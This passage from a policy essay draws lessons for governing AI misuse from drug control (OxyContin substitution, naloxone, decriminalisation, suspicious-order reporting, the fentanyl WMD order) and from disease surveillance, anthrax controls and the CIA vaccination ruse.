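In the 2000s many states limited sales of the over-the-counter cold medicines that small producers used to make methamphetamine. Because the laws took effect at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could compare states with and without them in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013). The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent, but the researchers found no evidence that people used less of the drug. Larger producers, many of them in Mexico, probably made up the difference. Small laboratories cause fires and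 poison people nearby, so closing a third of them was a gain, even though it made cold medicine harder to buy.

### OxyContin and heroin

The best evidence on substitution comes from a change Purdue Pharma made to OxyContin, its slow-release painkiller. People misused the pills by crushing them to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced them with a version that was much harder to crush, and misuse of OxyContin fell, as intended.

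Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, studied what people who had misused OxyContin did after its 2010 reformulation. They compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. Heroin deaths rose most in the states with the most misuse, and only after the change, as expected if the new pill pushed people to heroin. The three economists attributed a substantial share of the national rise in heroin deaths since 2010 to the reformulation, as much as 80 percent by one estimate. They found less evidence that opioid deaths as a whole had fallen.

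William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power reached a similar result in 2019 by looking for the month when each trend changed. Heroin deaths began to climb the month after the reformulation, and by their estimate each painkiller death it prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Powell and Pacula later found that the states most exposed to the reformulation also had faster growth in deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid.

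These comparisons cannot fully rule out that the same states would have developed a heroin problem anyway. Alpert and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for misuse of other painkillers, but heroin was also getting cheaper and easier to find in those years. The new pill may also have kept some people from starting, a benefit that would take years to appear in death records.

Suppose a restriction stops people from using one product, a share s of them switch to another, and the substitute is r times as harmful. The restriction lowers harm among those people only if s × r is less than 1. If half of them switch to something twice as deadly, the number of deaths among them doesn't change. Evans and colleagues' one-for-one estimate implies that s × r was about 1 for OxyContin.

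It is not always that high. Between 2010 and 2012 Florida closed many clinics that sold opioid prescriptions for cash. Alene Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues compared Florida's overdose deaths with North Carolina's and estimated that the crackdown saved about a thousand lives in just under three years. But their data end in 2012, before the worst of the heroin and fentanyl deaths.

The same condition applies to a chatbot. If one model refuses, a user can try another, including an open-weight model, and Tech Against Terrorism's test suggests that some models would help. A professional fraudster, like a person with an opioid dependence, has a steady reason to keep looking. People who act on impulse may not look further, so s is probably lower for them.

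A substitute AI model may also be less harmful than the one it replaces. Heroin was deadlier than the pills partly because buyers could not know the dose, whereas a weaker model is usually less useful to an attacker. But if the substitute runs on the attacker's own computer, nobody else can see the conversation, and police lose a possible warning.

The OxyContin case also shows how a company could mislead itself. Purdue could truthfully report that people were misusing its product less while the death toll stayed the same. An AI developer that counts only the harmful requests on its own service would have the same problem, because it could not tell users who gave up from users who left for a competitor. Learning whether a safeguard works requires counting harm across all the products people might use.

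Drug-policy experts call the movement of a problem from one place to another the "balloon" effect, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the OxyContin study. Alpert concludes there that disrupting the supply of one drug may not be enough, and that treating demand may work better. The AI equivalent of treatment is less obvious. It might be a crisis service for someone planning violence, but few such services would help with a person who sees fraud as a job.

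### Naloxone, Portugal and Oregon

Harm reduction aims to keep people alive even if they continue using drugs. One simple tool is naloxone, a medicine that reverses an opioid overdose. Alexander Walley and colleagues studied 19 Massachusetts communities in which programmes had trained drug users, their families and others to use it. Opioid overdose death rates were 27 percent lower in communities with modest enrolment than in those with none, and 46 percent lower where enrolment was high. The communities had chosen to take part, which weakens the comparison, but the larger difference at higher enrolment is encouraging.

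Research on state laws that widened access to naloxone is more divided. Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee found that the laws led to more opioid-related emergency visits and did not reduce deaths overall, and argued that people took more risks once an overdose seemed survivable. Rahi Abouk and colleagues separated the laws by type and found that deaths fell by about a quarter to a third within a few years where pharmacists could dispense naloxone on their own authority, while weaker laws had little effect. The simplest reading is that these laws save few lives unless they get the drug to people.

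The largest randomised test, the HEALing Communities Study, had disappointing results. It assigned 67 communities in four states either to receive help with naloxone, treatment and safer prescribing or to wait for it. Over the comparison year, the opioid death rate was 47.2 per 100,000 people in the communities that received help and 51.7 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Communities had started only 38 percent of their chosen measures when that year began, so the trial partly tested how fast local agencies can act and is weak evidence against naloxone itself.

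In July 2001, Portugal made possession of up to ten days' supply of any drug an administrative offence rather than a crime. Police send users to a local panel that can fine them, suggest treatment or do nothing. Selling drugs remains a crime. New HIV diagnoses among people who inject drugs fell from about a thousand in 2001 to a few dozen a year by the mid-2010s. Caitlin Hughes and Alex Stevens compared Portugal with its neighbours and reported less problematic use and less crowded courts, but slightly more adults who said they had used drugs. Portugal also expanded treatment and clean-needle programmes at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from changing the law.

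Oregon voters approved a similar approach in November 2020. From February 2021, the state treated possession of a small amount of drugs as a violation with a $100 fine, which the user could avoid by calling a helpline for a health screening. State auditors counted only about 120 calls in the first fifteen months, and the money for new treatment services arrived late. Public drug use became a political issue, and in 2024 legislators voted to make possession a crime again from that September, with programmes that let some people enter treatment instead of going to court.

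Noah Spencer estimated that decriminalisation caused 182 extra overdose deaths in Oregon in 2021, an increase of 23 percent. Spruha Joshi and colleagues found no effect in the first year. Michael Zoorob and colleagues showed that such estimates could conflict because fentanyl reached Oregon's drug supply at about the time the law changed. Once they accounted for its spread, the apparent effect of the law disappeared. Theirs seems the best of the three analyses, since fentanyl raised deaths wherever it arrived. Even if the law did not raise deaths, it promised treatment and for a long time delivered mostly unpaid fines. An AI company that replaces bans with warnings would also have to consider what, if anything, a warning leads to.

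### Why overdose deaths fell

American overdose deaths have since fallen faster than at any time on record. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, reports a 40.5 percent fall, from a peak of 112,418 deaths in the twelve months ending August 2023 to an estimated 66,937 in the twelve months ending April 2026. The decline is uneven. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports a 12 percent drop in the year to March 2026 but a rise in 430 counties, and Mann (2026), in *U.S. street drug deaths keep dropping*, describes surging deaths in a few Western states.

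Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, argue that much of the fall in American overdose deaths came from a major disruption in the fentanyl trade, possibly caused by Chinese government action against the chemicals used to make the drug. They combined American and Canadian government data with discussions among users on Reddit. Their best evidence is that deaths also fell sharply in Canada from around the same time. American border policy or naloxone laws could not have caused that, but a shortage of ingredients could affect both countries.

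The timing in individual American states fits less well. According to Dasgupta, 45 states reached their peak death rate before the middle of 2023, 25 of them by the end of 2021. A shock that began in mid or late 2023 cannot have started the decline in those states, but it could have deepened it, because the sharpest slowdown in deaths came in 2024 in every region. Cocaine deaths also fell, though more slowly than opioid deaths. This is weaker evidence against the shock explanation than it seems, because many people who die with cocaine in their bodies have also taken fentanyl.

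Other researchers think several causes contributed to the fall in overdose deaths. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the drug war, praised the supply-shock paper but rejected single-cause explanations, pointing to naloxone, safer habits and adaptation by users. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* raises the possibility that many of the people at highest risk have already died. In NPR's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026), researchers credit expanded health care, naloxone and the Biden administration's agreement with China. The White House credits President Trump's border security and attacks on drug gangs, but deaths had already fallen by about a third before he returned to office.

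The methamphetamine case suggests that if a shortage alone explained the fall in deaths, they should have begun to rise again once traffickers found new ingredients, which took them months in 1995. This decline has lasted more than three years. Either the shortage has been unusually persistent, as Australia's heroin shortage of 2001 was, or something else is also keeping people alive. The CDC now collects data that could help to separate these explanations. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Donnell, 2026) tracks what form the drugs took at death scenes and how much fentanyl appeared in urine samples up to September 2026. It was published in early December, whereas ATF released its 2024 gun-trace figures only this summer.

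Suppliers keep changing the drugs they sell. Fortune (2026) reports that a federally funded laboratory in Pennsylvania identified 27 new drugs in all of 2025 and 23 in less than five months of 2026. One of them, cychlorphine, may be up to ten times as strong as fentanyl. A regulator that bans substances one at a time will always be somewhat behind, and so would an AI safeguard that relies on a list of known dangerous requests.

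### The duty to report suspicious orders

Drug law also provides a working precedent for requiring companies to monitor their customers. Since 1971 a federal regulation has required companies that make or distribute controlled drugs to have a system for detecting suspicious orders from pharmacies and to report those orders to the DEA. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from the normal pattern, but the regulation sets no numerical thresholds. In 2006 and 2007 the DEA told the companies by letter that they must also hold a suspicious order until they had resolved the suspicion.

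Drug distributors failed badly in their duty to report suspicious orders. Between 2008 and 2013, McKesson filled more than 1.6 million orders from its Colorado warehouse and reported 16 of them as suspicious, all connected with one customer. Distributors shipped nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. Employees at another distributor, Masters Pharmaceutical, released many orders that its computer system had flagged as unusual, without investigating them properly. In 2017, a federal appeals court upheld the DEA's decision to revoke Masters' licence.

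The companies had a reason not to look hard, since each order they held was a lost sale. Each could also see only its own shipments, so a pharmacy that split its orders among several distributors might look normal to all of them. The DEA could see sales of the main opioids by all distributors, because they had to report them. But in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the agency had made little use of this data to find suspicious buyers, and that its central database held suspicious-order reports from only eight of about 1,400 registered companies. Most reports went to local field offices, where they often stayed.

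Distributors argue that they were filling orders from licensed pharmacies, which were filling prescriptions from licensed doctors, and that the DEA set the limits on national production. The DEA raised the limit for oxycodone by nearly 400 percent between 2002 and 2013. This criticism of the agency is fair, but it does not explain the volume of pills shipped to Kermit, West Virginia.

Fines did not change drug distributors' behavior much. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 for failing to report suspicious orders and $150 million in 2017 for doing it again. Lawsuits by states and local governments led to larger changes. Under settlements that took effect in 2022, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, and Johnson & Johnson up to $5 billion. The three distributors also agreed to stop shipping suspicious orders, to keep sales staff out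 of decisions about them, and to send their data to an independent clearinghouse that can see a pharmacy's orders from all three.

Those terms would suit AI firms better than the 1971 rule would, for the same reasons that the rule failed. A monitoring duty on developers would need a definition of what to report, reviewers whose pay does not depend on keeping customers, a way to detect users who spread requests over several services, and an agency able to read the reports. The last requirement is easy to neglect. American banks, which risk heavy penalties if they miss a suspicious transaction, now file more than four million reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up.

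The comparison has limits. A drug distributor knows who its customers are, and anyone can compare a pharmacy's pill count with the town's population. An AI developer often has only an email address, and no baseline exists for how many questions about poisons a user would normally ask. False positives also did harm in the drug case. After the settlements, some pharmacies struggled to obtain buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, because larger orders exceeded the distributors' limits. In 2024, federal officials asked distributors to reconsider how they applied the rules to buprenorphine.

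### Fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction

Under the two-regime proposal's definitions, fentanyl deaths are diffuse harm, because they come from millions of separate sales to people who mostly intended to take a drug. On 15 December 2025, President Trump signed an order designating illicit fentanyl and its main ingredients as weapons of mass destruction. The White House's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) calls the drug "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic", because two milligrams can kill. In the DEA's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), the agency's administrator calls it "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case".

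The order changed fewer powers than its title suggests. *When Is a Drug a Weapon?* (Del Terzo and Dunne, 2025) points out that a president cannot amend a statute, and that American law has at least four definitions of a weapon of mass destruction. Some depend on the type of weapon and others on how many people it could hurt. AI developers face the same choice when they draw a line between small-scale harms and state-scale threats. The criminal statute depends on type and sets no minimum number of casualties, so prosecutors have used it against people with pipe bombs. But it covers chemical weapons "designed or intended" to cause death or serious injury, and drug dealers normally don't intend to kill their customers.

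The table follows Del Terzo and Dunne's analysis of the order's five instructions.

| Instruction | What it adds to existing powers |
|---|---|
| Prosecute traffickers and seek longer sentences | Very little: prosecutors could already do both |
| Act against traffickers' assets and banks | Little for freezing assets; permanent seizure becomes easier if courts accept fentanyl as a WMD |
| Decide whether the military should help the Justice Department | Potentially a lot: a WMD emergency is an exception to the limits on soldiers doing police work |
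| Add fentanyl to military plans for chemical incidents | Possibly wider use of the military's chemical response teams |
| Use WMD intelligence to find smuggling networks | Uncertain: Congress has not clearly authorised the relevant office to work on fentanyl |

The order is more defensible than its critics usually allow. A kilogram of fentanyl contains about 500,000 potentially lethal doses, and some statutes classify weapons by what they could do, regardless of intent. In 2002 Russian forces used a gas derived from fentanyl against hostage-takers in a Moscow theatre, and it killed more than 110 of the hostages. A government would be right to plan for a deliberate attack of that kind under a national-security regime, but that plan would have little to do with the pills that kill most American victims.

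Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* describes the problems with putting fentanyl under the same label as weapons of mass destruction. Plots involving such weapons are very rare, while fentanyl dealing is widespread, so police cannot give every sale the attention they would give a radiological bomb. Many dealers are users who share drugs with friends, and the threat of a terrorism charge may stop them from calling an ambulance. The essay also warns that adding more drugs to the list could weaken controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Security agencies that aim to prevent every incident have no sensible response to tens of thousands of deaths a year, except to ask for more powers.

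The Copenhagen School's account of how issues become security issues fits this case well. Deaths had been falling for more than two years when Trump signed the order, so the danger had not suddenly grown. At the signing, Trump said two to three hundred thousand people die every year, a figure that Michigan Public's *Trump designates street fentanyl as WMD, escalating militarization of drug war* (2025) calls wildly inflated. Annual deaths from all drugs peaked at about 112,000 in 2023.

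Much of what followed the order had already begun, so it is hard to attribute to the order alone. The U.S. Department of War's *Officials Provide Progress Update on Major Operation 1 Year After its Launch* (2026) describes a campaign that started three months before the order and included strikes on boats that the government said were carrying drugs. The strikes mainly concerned cocaine, because fentanyl reaches the United States largely by land from Mexico. The Buehler Center for Health Policy & Economics (2026), at Northwestern University, found that the cocaine death rate stayed at 5.8 per 100,000 from August to December 2025 and slipped to 5.7 in January, so the strikes had no immediate effect. Castillo's *Secretario de Guerra de EU advierte que cárteles son objetivos militares* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned in August 2026 that cartels would become military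 targets if they moved drugs by land or threatened Americans.

Health programmes have meanwhile lost support. Fortune describes federal cuts to programmes that aim to prevent overdoses and infections, and CBS News reports that officials are moving away from clean-syringe programmes and hotlines for people to call while using drugs. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) had argued that overdoses need public-health action, not militarised policing. The order did not cut any of these budgets, and the administration might have cut them without it. But the same officials were choosing between the two approaches, and the new label made the militarised one much easier to defend.

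One security-style measure may have worked. If the supply-shock explanation is right, Chinese restrictions on chemicals saved more lives than any domestic programme. Agreements with other governments to control materials are a standard national-security tool, and here one would have worked against a diffuse harm. The restrictions came from diplomacy in 2023, two years before the order. An AI regime could similarly use export or supply controls against common harms without moving responsibility for those harms, along with all the emergency powers, to a security agency.

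### Where criminal law did the governing

Most Americans who used or sold drugs during these decades encountered the government mainly through the police. In 2019 police made about 1.56 million drug arrests, roughly 87 percent of them for possession. The DEA, which carried out the 1995 operation, is a law-enforcement agency. Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2007 and again in 2020. Oregon's experiment ended when legislators restored a criminal penalty.

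Fentanyl is no exception. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, permanently put chemical variants of the drug in the strictest legal category and extended long minimum sentences to them. Several states let prosecutors charge the supplier of a fatal dose with homicide. In October 2026, ten months after the order, officials announced charges against a Washington, D.C., man accused of selling the pills that killed a 20-year-old in Virginia (Calabrese 2026, *DC man charged with selling fatal dose of fentanyl*).

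A serious objection to dividing AI misuse between public health and national security is that the division leaves out the criminal courts, which would probably handle most cases. Using a chatbot to defraud pensioners is a crime, and so is using one to build a bomb, whatever the bomb's size. Courts already have rules of evidence, rights for the accused and a scale of punishments, all of which a new health or security agency would have to invent.

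Drug policy has relied mainly on law enforcement, with poor results. The overdose death rate rose from 1.1 per 100,000 people in 1979 to more than 32 at its peak, during decades of heavy enforcement. Fear of arrest also kept people from calling for help, so nearly every state has passed a law protecting callers from some drug charges. Prosecutors could punish the sellers they caught, but new sellers replaced them as long as demand remained.

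Criminal law was weakest where no single person had clearly committed a crime. A distributor that filled one large order from a licensed pharmacy had usually done nothing a jury would consider a crime, and neither had the employee who approved it. The harm came from many such orders together, and addressing it took a reporting duty, a national database and finally thousands of civil lawsuits. An AI developer whose model answers a million slightly careless questions would be in much the same position.

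## What disease control shows about counting harms and about mixing health with security

Health departments have struggled to get useful reports and act on them for much longer than the DEA has. In 1878 Congress authorised federal health officials to collect figures on cholera, smallpox, plague and yellow fever (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011, *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006*). Every state now collects reports on a list of diseases. Incident surveillance of AI misuse would have to borrow health departments' methods. These agencies have also worked with the police, the army and intelligence services on biological weapons, with mixed results.

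### How health departments count

Counting cases takes time and money, so officials first decide which diseases to count. CDC's *Lesson 5*, part of a training course in epidemiology, lists the usual criteria, which include how common and deadly the disease is, whether it spreads, whether it is preventable or treatable, and whether the health system could respond fast enough to use the numbers.

Officials then write a case definition, which specifies what to count. For listeriosis, a bacterial infection that people usually catch from food, a confirmed case requires both a matching illness and a laboratory finding of the bacterium somewhere normally sterile, such as the blood. The definition may differ from the one doctors use when treating patients, because its purpose is to make counts from different states comparable. Changing the definition can change the count sharply. When the CDC widened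 its definition of AIDS in 1993, the number of reported cases more than doubled in a year, though the epidemic had not grown by that much.

Compulsory notification requires the people who see cases to report them. Oregon State University's *Surveillance* gives the example of a nurse practitioner who diagnoses measles and tells the local health department, which tells the state, which tells the CDC. How quickly cases must be reported depends on what officials will do with the reports. They need to know about hepatitis A within a week to stop it spreading, but for colon cancer a year may be soon enough. A count for each county is enough for some diseases, but for sexually transmitted infections officials need names and addresses so that they can find the patient's partners. So even surveillance in the epidemiologist's sense sometimes involves following individuals, and patients have to trust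 that the health department will use their names only for that purpose.

Many cases never reach officials. Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues found that, for 49 of the 53 diseases they examined, fewer than half the cases were reported. *Endemic, Notifiable Bioterrorism-Related Diseases, United States, 1992–1999* gives national estimates of reporting completeness ranging from 9 to 99 percent, with severe illnesses such as plague reported more completely than mild ones. Compulsory notification therefore suits rare and alarming events much better than common ones.

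For common diseases, many countries collect regular reports from a smaller group of clinics and hospitals, called sentinel sites. In Japan, every physician had to report the most serious diseases immediately, while sentinel sites sent weekly or monthly totals for others, according to *Overview of Infectious Disease Surveillance System in Japan, 1999-2005*. Sentinel sites cannot give a full count, but officials can follow the trend if the same sites report in the same way each week.

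A count also needs a denominator, the number of people or events among which the cases occurred. American sentinel clinics report both their visits for flu-like illness and their visits for any reason. CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-Like-Illness Reported by ILINet 2025-2026 Season* lists 68,779 flu-like visits out of 2,269,476 in the last full week of November 2025, or 3 percent, up from 2.5 percent the week before. Flu-like visits rose by only 5 percent, but total visits fell by 14 percent, probably because patients postponed routine appointments for Thanksgiving. A denominator can therefore mislead too if analysts don't know why it changed.

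The last element is a threshold for action, which officials set in advance. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, tells its health staff that every disease under surveillance must have a case definition and a threshold. For flu, CDC's *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States* explains that officials take the average percentage of visits for flu-like illness in non-flu weeks over the previous three seasons and add two standard deviations. If ordinary weeks followed a bell curve, about one in 40 would exceed that threshold by chance alone. The national threshold was 2.2 percent in 2018. By December 2025 it was 3.1 percent, and visits were just above it at 3.2 percent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu admissions hit 3rd-highest early season level in 15 years* (2025). A threshold based on recent seasons catches sudden jumps but can miss a slow rise, because the baseline rises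 too.

Officials sometimes count symptoms when they cannot wait for a diagnosis. After the attacks of September 2001, New York City set up a system to do this so that it could catch a biological attack early. The CDC course describes a hypothetical man who inhales anthrax, buys a painkiller two days later, and sees two sets of doctors who miss the disease. His case enters the health department's records on day seven. A system that tracked pharmacy sales and ambulance calls might detect a large attack days sooner. But most of its alarms would be false, as with the AI classifier, because coughs are far more common than anthrax.

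### Counting AI misuse

The first difficulty in counting AI harms would be defining a case. So many people use chatbots that police will find one on the phone of almost any young suspect, much as they find a search history. A useful definition might count a case as confirmed only when investigators have the conversation and it helped with some step of the crime, and as probable when a victim or offender describes such help. Some of the ICCT's eleven plots might then not count as confirmed, but those that remained would be cases where a chatbot was known to have helped.

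Sentinel sites look promising for tracking fraud and threats. A few dozen police forces, banks and poison centres could check every case they handle for AI involvement, whether or not it made the news. Their total caseload would supply a denominator, so researchers could measure what share of frauds involved a cloned voice and whether that share was rising. They could not measure how often a given model helps a fraudster per million conversations, because only the developers know how many conversations there are. It therefore matters who holds the data.

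The main source for counting AI harms has been the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection built largely from news stories. By October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a collection can reveal. Sean McGregor, who co-wrote the paper, works for the organisation behind the database, so the paper is partly a study of his own organisation's data. A growing count could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. People outside the field sometimes draw conclusions before the cause is known. Four days after a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", the *Guardian* reported the claim as the finding of a study.

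Abraham and colleagues propose that experts classify each type of harm into one of six phases, as governments did with COVID-19 when case counts were unreliable.

| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has looked |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the technology, without effective controls |
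| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady high rate that controls have not lowered |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe results |
| Rare, mitigated | Few and mild incidents, with working controls |

Regulators could monitor a harm from a distance in the first two phases and send investigators when it reaches the third or fourth. A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for instance when a safeguard stops working.

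Abraham and colleagues tested whether software could assign these phases from press reports, using self-driving cars because a better record of their incidents exists. California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. The database held 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025. In the period that both records cover, it never showed more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123), and allowing for delays in press coverage hardly strengthened the correlation.

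The researchers then ran the same phase rules on both records and measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 when two classifications always match and 0 when they match no more often than chance would produce. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, and chance would have given 9.7 percent:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Press reports were almost no help to the software in predicting which phase the official record would show. The database had no incidents in over half the months, whereas the state had some every month.

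Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the cars drove more, so incidents per mile seemed to fall. The researchers take this as a sign that growth in use, rather than growing danger, explains the incident numbers. That reading is reasonable, but the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.274). They conclude more firmly that incident counts without exposure data cannot show whether a technology has become more dangerous or more popular.

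They also argue that people can succeed where the software failed. They read the press reports themselves and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the spread of Cruise's cars in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. This is weak evidence for expert panels, because they had already analysed the official data. They acknowledge that their turning points show when companies put cars on the road or took them off, not when the cars became more or less safe.

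The second test, on deepfakes, had no official record to check against. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated use from the "stars" that programmers had given to eight open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, counting older stars for less. They also adjusted for public interest using Google searches. After these corrections, the 296 incidents showed a jump in risk in March 2022, about a year before the raw numbers surged, and the risk stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The jump still appeared after many changes to the model's settings.

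The label for the new phase was less certain. The standard rules classed it as "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers chose "endemic, unmitigated" because they knew of no outside measure that had reduced the risk overall. Their judgement may well be right, but a regulator would draw opposite lessons from the two labels. They also found that deepfake risk fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, and that later international declarations and laws had no visible benefit. They suggest that measures work when they reach a platform that many users pass through. The TikTok result needs confirming because there were so few incidents in 2020, but it is consistent with the case of the gun files, which export officials could remove from one website but not from the internet.

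Abraham and colleagues want compulsory reporting, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most serious incidents to 15 days for the mildest, and legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. Misuse will still be harder to count than crashes, because a crash leaves a damaged car and usually a witness, while a fraudster hides the method and the victim may never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic. The self-driving test therefore probably overstates how much press reports can show about misuse.

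### Anthrax, and who may handle it

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Health agencies and the FBI both took on the case because its death toll placed it among diffuse harms while the weapon made it a national-security matter.

The 2001 anthrax attack came to light through ordinary medical care, when a Florida doctor suspected anthrax in a patient and called the health department. A state laboratory and the CDC confirmed the diagnosis within days. Anthrax was already a notifiable disease, with a case definition and a phone number for reporting. Epidemiologists then traced the infections to post offices and newsrooms while the FBI traced the letters.

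The criminal investigation and the public-health response overlapped awkwardly. Detectives treat a powder as evidence for a trial and prefer to say little about it, whereas health officials want to warn every doctor who might see the next patient. The worst mistake, though, was medical. Officials believed that sealed envelopes would not leak, so they quickly gave antibiotics to staff in the Senate building, where an aide had opened a letter, but not to workers at the Washington post office that had sorted it. Two of those workers died. The FBI and the CDC later wrote a joint handbook that encourages them to share information early and interview patients together.

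The criminal case took much longer. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone, but he died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors brought charges. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had lawful access to anthrax.

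The select agent programme governs that access. Congress created its first version in 1996, after an Ohio man ordered plague bacteria by post. The early rules covered transfers between laboratories, and after the anthrax letters Congress extended them to anyone who possesses a listed agent. The CDC runs the programme for agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture runs it for those that threaten animals and plants. Laboratories must register, allow inspections and report losses. The FBI checks each person who wants access against criminal and other records.

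This is probably the best working model of the two regimes operating together. Health and agriculture officials, who understand the research, write the rules and carry out inspections, while the security agency answers one narrow question about each applicant. But a records check looks for past problems, and Ivins kept working with anthrax for years after the checks began. Vetting also doesn't prevent carelessness. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that one of its laboratories in Utah had been mistakenly shipping live anthrax across the country.

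The controls also have drawbacks. M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues reported in 2010 that, after the new laws, each million dollars of funding produced between a half and a fifth as many papers on anthrax and Ebola as before. Some of that fall may reflect a rush of new money to teams that had not yet published. Because the programme covers only the pathogens on its list, it may not cover one that someone designs with AI tools.

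### A vaccination campaign as cover

In 2011 the CIA used a health programme as cover for an intelligence operation. It suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and wanted DNA from the children there to compare with that of his late sister. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, describe how the agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers without telling them the purpose. They began giving real hepatitis B vaccines in a poor part of the city in March, then moved to the suburb where the compound stood. It is still unclear if they obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the *Guardian* revealed the ruse in July.

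The Pakistani Taliban used the news to accuse vaccinators of spying, and claimed that polio drops were a plot to sterilise Muslims. To measure the effect, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compared children who had passed the usual age for vaccination before the news broke with children who reached it afterwards. They tested whether vaccination fell more between the two groups in districts where Islamist parties were popular than elsewhere, because parents in those districts were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's version.

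In districts at the 90th percentile of support for Islamist parties, vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent relative to districts at the 10th percentile. Polio also rose. Each standard deviation of extra support was associated with 0.8 more cases per district, equal to the district average. The government had run vaccination drives as intensively in these districts as in others, so the change came from parents and not from a shortage of vaccine. Families also became less likely to take sick children to qualified doctors. The fall in vaccination was larger for girls, as one would expect if parents believed the rumour about sterilisation.

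The study compares one district with another, so it can't show how much trust fell across Pakistan as a whole, and it measures the ruse and the propaganda together. Hostility to polio campaigns also predated the ruse. *Islamist insurgency and the war against polio* describes a year-long boycott in northern Nigeria in 2003, which led to outbreaks in 20 countries, and a ban by Pakistani militants in 2007. Some people already suspected that vaccinators were spies, and the CIA gave them a true example.

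The ruse also harmed vaccinators. Badizadegan and Thompson (2025), in *Collateral damage from violent incidents*, found 362 violent incidents connected with polio vaccination between 1998 and 2024, in which 359 people died. Pakistan accounted for 69 percent of the deaths and injuries, and attacks there increased substantially after the ruse, though drone strikes and the wider insurgency also drove the violence. The researchers could not find out how many people worked on the campaigns, so this is another count without a denominator.

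The deans of twelve American schools of public health protested to President Obama about the CIA's vaccination ruse. In May 2014 the White House replied that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes or their workers in its operations, a policy its director had adopted in August 2013. Emails released by the CIA (2019) show that a spokesperson hoped publicity would deprive militants of an excuse for attacking vaccinators. The promise came three years after the ruse and covers only vaccination, not other health work.

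Joint work in 2001 did no comparable damage to trust in health workers because the FBI worked on the case openly, whereas the parents in Pakistan did not know who they were dealing with. Counting AI misuse would depend on the same kind of trust. People will be less likely to tell a hospital honestly whether a chatbot suggested an overdose, or to give a bank their messages after a fraud, if they suspect that an intelligence service is collecting the information.

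### What a security label buys

People who work on health have nevertheless often asked for diseases to be treated as security threats. In January 2000 the UN Security Council held a debate on AIDS in Africa, its first on a health issue. Campaigners hoped that presidents and finance ministers would give AIDS more attention if it was presented as a threat to stability rather than as a disease of the poor.

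Treating a health problem as a security threat tends to bring in money. The United States spent well under $1 billion on civilian biodefence in 2001 and several billion dollars a year soon after the anthrax letters. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion to buy vaccines and treatments that had almost no commercial market. In 2020 Operation Warp Speed, which health and defence officials ran together, paid companies to manufacture COVID-19 vaccines before trials had shown that they worked. The first vaccines reached Americans that December. Public-health agencies can rarely take financial risks that large, and this one saved many lives.

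In *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), the political scientist Stefan Elbe weighs the arguments for and against calling AIDS a security issue. Elbe accepts that the label can raise money and press governments to act. But it may also move decisions from health ministries and charities to armies and intelligence services, which have the power to override patients' rights. It also encourages governments to treat soldiers and officials first, since they matter most to the survival of the state. Elbe concludes that people who use the label should know these risks and try to limit them, but does not rule out using it.

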